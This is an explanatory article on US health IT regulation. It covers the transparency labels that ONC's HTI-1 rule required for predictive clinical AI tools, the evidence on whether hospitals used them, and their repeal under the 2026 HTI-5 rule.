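Disclosure helps only people who can understand it. Ellzy, who is also a physician, pointed out that a doctor with a 20-minute appointment may have five minutes left to decide on treatment. He wanted something he could "digest in seconds", not a narrative about the population studied. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* raised the related concern that the rule left providers to interpret technical information in formats chosen by developers.

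Tripathi agreed with Ellzy. He explained that ONC had proposed making the information available to everyone who used a tool, but many commenters had warned that it would clutter screens and confuse people. Under the final rule, Mayo Clinic, for example, could give the label to its governance committee, which would decide what to turn on for front-line staff. By May 2024 he had heard from providers that planned to use the disclosures in governing their AI, and some had begun to demand the same information from outside developers.

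That is a good answer for Mayo Clinic, but it changes who the label is for. Two days before that conversation, Tripathi had told Congress that the rule "empowers clinicians, first and foremost". Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, went further in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, August 2026). He argued that the disclosures were meant to give procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees a common basis for comparing vendors, and had never been mainly for clinicians at the bedside. This describes the final rule better than it describes the proposal, which ONC had presented as helping users decide whether to apply a prediction "at the time and place of care".

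A small hospital may have no such committee, or none with anyone trained to evaluate a model. Healthcare Dive reported that 86% of hospitals in health systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. These figures measure use, not expertise, but the independent hospitals that use these tools probably have fewer specialists to consult. Larger institutions struggle too. In its response to the White House's AI action plan, UC San Diego warned that health systems lacked the expertise and resources to keep AI-related harms from reaching clinicians and patients.

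HTI-1 required plain language, which partly addresses the problem. A pharmacist doesn't need statistics to understand that a model has never been tested outside the hospitals where its developer built it. For harder questions, Ron Wyatt of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine suggested in 2023 that the information should be public, so that academic researchers and other developers could examine it. A hospital without its own analyst could then have relied on their analysis, but ONC did not make the labels public.

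## Whether the label was used, and its repeal in 2026

HTI-1 was based on the assumption that hospitals and clinicians would read the labels and choose better tools as a result. In December 2025, less than a year after the first labels were due, ONC called that assumption "incorrect" and proposed to drop the requirement. Neither ONC nor the labels' defenders had much evidence about whether the labels had worked.

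### From proposal to final rule

On 20 January 2025, the day Tripathi left office, President Trump revoked two executive orders that ONC had cited in HTI-1, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. Three days later, a new order directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the aim of American dominance in AI. ONC conceded in the Federal Register that it had proposed its transparency requirements more than six months before the revoked AI order existed. It still presented their removal as a way to comply with the new order, because they had shared many of the revoked order's aims.

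HHS announced the proposed rule, HTI-5, on 22 December 2025, as Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) reported. Thomas Keane, a physician, was National Coordinator by then. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one for decision support. Comments closed on 27 February 2026.

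ONC released the final text of the HTI-5 rule on 26 October. The rule cut 14 health IT certification criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, ONC published the rule on 28 October, and it takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

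Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, described the result as significantly scaled back. The American Hospital Association (2026) had asked ONC to keep the privacy and security criteria, the criterion for sending records when a patient changes providers, and the decision support criterion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements and allowed the older document format for such transfers for several more years. But ONC removed the model cards as planned. The executive order on AI may explain why ONC made concessions on the other requests but not on decision support.

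The California Department of Justice (2026) argued in its comment letter that an executive order could not justify the change by itself. It cited federal court decisions holding that agencies carrying out a president's directive must still give adequate reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules. ONC did give other reasons, so the dispute is largely about whether they were adequate.

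HTI-5 removes three paragraphs of (b)(11). Paragraph (iv) contains the source attributes, paragraph (v) lets users see and change them, and paragraph (vi) requires intervention risk management. The rule also removes § 170.402(b)(4), the duty to keep the attributes and risk practices up to date. The criterion remains, so certified software must still let users select both evidence-based and predictive DSIs. ONC's proposal also kept the function that lets users give feedback on evidence-based alerts.

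Paragraph (iv) covers both predictive tools and evidence-based ones, for which it lists 13 attributes. ONC proposed to delete all of it, and Pennic lists the paragraph among the final removals. If the whole paragraph is removed, the duty to show which guideline a reminder is based on will also end. That duty is unrelated to machine learning and was introduced by ONC in 2012.

### Did anyone read the labels?

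In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the requirements had led a hospital to drop a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. ONC added that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It cited an April 2025 letter for this claim from the EHR Association, a trade group of health record software developers, whose members bore the cost of the labels.

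ONC's lack of public evidence proves little about how much hospitals used the labels, because HTI-1 didn't require developers to report how often users opened them. The labels also weren't public, so outside researchers could not easily count how many entries read "Unknown" or "Not available".

ONC was also unlikely to have evidence of the labels' use, because it published its proposal before their first year ended and so could not have had a full year of results. For another criterion, on reconciling medication lists from different providers, ONC cited developers' test results from real-world use in 2024, which showed, among other things, that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications.

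The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked ONC what literature review or monitoring it had used to conclude that the requirements were ineffective. AMIA wrote that there was "insufficient empirical evidence" to judge the requirements, and did not claim that they were effective. It called the repeal premature.

Some testimony suggests that hospitals used the labels. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organizations, had heard from hospitals that the criterion was one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and introduce AI tools. According to AMIA, health systems request and review model cards from record vendors and other developers when they consider adopting AI. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide for hospitals, includes the source attributes in its intake checklist for clinical AI and reports that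 several major academic medical centers adopted the model card format because of the rule. It also tells hospitals to complete all 31 attributes for models they build themselves, which HTI-1 did not require.

None of this testimony includes a count of hospitals or of decisions that a label changed. The American Hospital Association did not name a tool that a hospital had rejected or restricted because of its label. Its account is still better evidence about purchasing than the developers' letter, because it comes from the organizations that buy the tools.

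ONC's final reasons also focused on clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The post reports that a large majority of comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the label were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

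HTI-1 allowed hospitals to show the labels only to a committee. Nurses at such a hospital would never open one, even if the committee found them useful, so how often clinicians opened the labels is a poor measure of whether the rule worked.

AMIA argued that a label can matter even to a doctor who doesn't read it. Its physician members said they would not trust an AI tool without at least the chance to assess how its developer had trained it. The letter also cited a February 2025 American Medical Association survey, in which 78% of physicians said it was useful to have information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. The survey compared attitudes in 2023 and 2024, before developers had to supply labels, so it can't show whether physicians used them.

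California's evidence has the same limit. In 2022 its attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. The California Department of Justice also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The hospitals' answers are more persuasive than the survey because they admit a weakness, whereas members of a group founded to promote trustworthy AI were always likely to call transparency important.

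California argued that if providers found the labels hard to use, ONC should have revised them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) suggested a shorter set of disclosures covering a tool's intended role, users and workflows, its intended patients and exclusions, and its known failures, including situations where it commonly misses disease. A radiologist could read such a list quickly, so it would have met the complaint about clinicians' time while keeping the information most likely to change how they use a tool.

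### What the labels cost

ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. According to Pennic, it is the value of net savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, with no end date, discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, close to the published total. About half of that value comes from savings more than ten years away.

The total doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the model cards. ONC estimated that the proposal would save $1.53 billion by removing 34 criteria, and that the final rule would save $1.55 billion by removing only 14. Either removing the 20 criteria that ONC kept would have saved very little, or ONC changed how it calculated the savings. Dividing $1.55 billion by the number of changes therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of what the model cards cost.

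In HTI-1, ONC expected the labels to save more than they cost. It estimated that they could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone, by leading hospitals to use models that detect more cases. That upper figure exceeds the projected savings from all of HTI-5. ONC now believes that hospitals are not realizing the predicted benefits, and it has found no published research showing that labels improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. The original estimate was optimistic because it depended on hospitals choosing more sensitive models, even though ONC never required a label to state a model's sensitivity.

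Developers told ONC that the decision support criterion was costly, but some of their complaints were not about the labels. HTI-1 required certified software to support predictive tools that use any item in the United States Core Data for Interoperability, the federal standard list of patient data. The list includes phone numbers, which few predictive models need. ONC proposed to limit the requirement to fewer kinds of data, a change it expected to reduce the burden significantly and could have made while keeping the labels.

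The remaining costs were smaller than the setup costs because, as AMIA pointed out, developers had already made the investment needed to comply, leaving mostly maintenance. This argument is strong for established vendors with few new tools, but weaker for vendors that often release new models and for new companies, which would have to build all the fields before certifying their first product. In the final rule, ONC argued more broadly that lower barriers to certification would bring in competitors and give providers more choice.

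ONC's claim that the requirements discouraged innovation is harder to judge. The agency's only evidence in the proposal was what developers had told it. California replied that model cards could speed up development by making test results easier to share, and that hospitals would adopt AI more widely if they trusted it. Neither side cited measurements of the effect on investment or adoption.

Developers welcomed the final rule in general terms. In a statement on the day of its release, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and had not finalized some proposals that worried its members. The statement does not mention model cards.

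### Uneven rules and other regulators

In its 2025 letter, the EHR Association had also objected that ONC imposed "rigorous requirements" on certified software but not on "the many other tech companies working in this space". ONC agreed that it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike. The complaint was fair, since HTI-1 placed no duties on companies that sold similar models directly to hospitals.

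HTI-5 settles this by releasing the record vendors from the requirement, though they supply more hospitals with predictive models than any other source. California called this a "lowest common denominator" approach and argued that ONC's standards influence the wider market because nearly all hospitals use certified software. AMIA's testimony that health systems also ask other developers for model cards gives this argument some support.

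ONC's view that the FDA should deal with the safety of algorithms leaves a large gap. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A no-show predictor is one example, because federal law does not count software for administrative tasks, such as appointment scheduling, as a medical device. AMIA added that recent FDA guidance on decision support had narrowed the agency's oversight further, and that this made ONC's requirements more important.

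The nondiscrimination rule covers more tools but addresses only discrimination. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group would perform badly without obviously being discriminatory.

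The duty under Section 1557 also falls on the provider, which often can't see the inputs a vendor's tool uses. HTI-1's label disclosed several of them. The California Department of Justice argued that providers will find it much harder to comply with Section 1557 without the label. ONC is thus relying on the nondiscrimination rule while removing one of the easiest ways for hospitals to follow it.

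### What hospitals can still rely on

HTI-5 ends the duty to provide labels but does not forbid them, so a developer may keep its labels in certified software after 28 December 2026. These labels will become less reliable with time. A developer could retrain a model in 2027 and leave the 2025 description in place, and the certification program would no longer require a correction.

Hospitals can instead demand the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require details of a tool's training data, validation and monitoring plan in the purchase agreement, and again with every model update. A contract can require more than HTI-1 did, including the sensitivity and prevalence figures that the rule's label could omit. It can also apply to tools from companies that HTI-1 did not cover.

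But a hospital needs lawyers, technical staff and some bargaining power to get such terms. A small rural hospital that depends on one record vendor mostly can't threaten to buy elsewhere, as a large health system can. AMIA warned that developers might start charging extra for functions they no longer have to include, at prices smaller organizations could not afford. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports a similar concern from the Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices. It told HHS that the proposal would affect requirements that gave practices consistent information about AI tools.

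Voluntary model cards could spare hospitals from writing their own questions. CHAI has introduced its model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to the California Department of Justice. A shared format gives buyers some of the consistency that HTI-1 provided, but a developer with poor results can decline to fill out the card.

State law mainly helps after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general advised in 2025 that a provider could break state law by double-booking patients because an AI system predicts they are the type of person who misses appointments. That is close to the example Tripathi had used to argue for the label. Texas's attorney general settled in 2024 with a health care AI developer over false claims about its products. Such enforcement may deter developers from misleading hospitals, but it doesn't give a hospital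 the facts it needs before it turns on a tool.

Hospitals can also test and monitor tools themselves. Nonalgorithmic suggests recording which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to cover a treatment before it is given. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. A hospital that kept similar records for a sepsis alert could find out how often the alert is wrong on its own wards, which might not appear on even a complete vendor label.
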